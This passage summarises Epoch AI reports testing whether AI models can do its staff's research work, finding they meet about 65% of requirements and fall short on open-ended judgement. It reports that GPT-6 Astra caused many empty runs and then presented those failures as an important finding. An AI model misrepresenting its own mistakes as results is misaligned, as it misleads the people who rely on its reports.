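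The research group Epoch AI tested models on its staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two best models met 65% of the requirements for human work. Work that meets only 65% of the requirements still fails, because a person has to find and fix the rest. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then presented the failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. But Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Anthropic's Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try.

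In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that all six models tested, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, fell short of the employee standard. In the October test, Hong and colleagues had found that models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended tasks that required judgement. That weakness matters for cumulative culture because somebody has to recognise which results are worth building on. If agents can't do this reliably, people remain a bottleneck.
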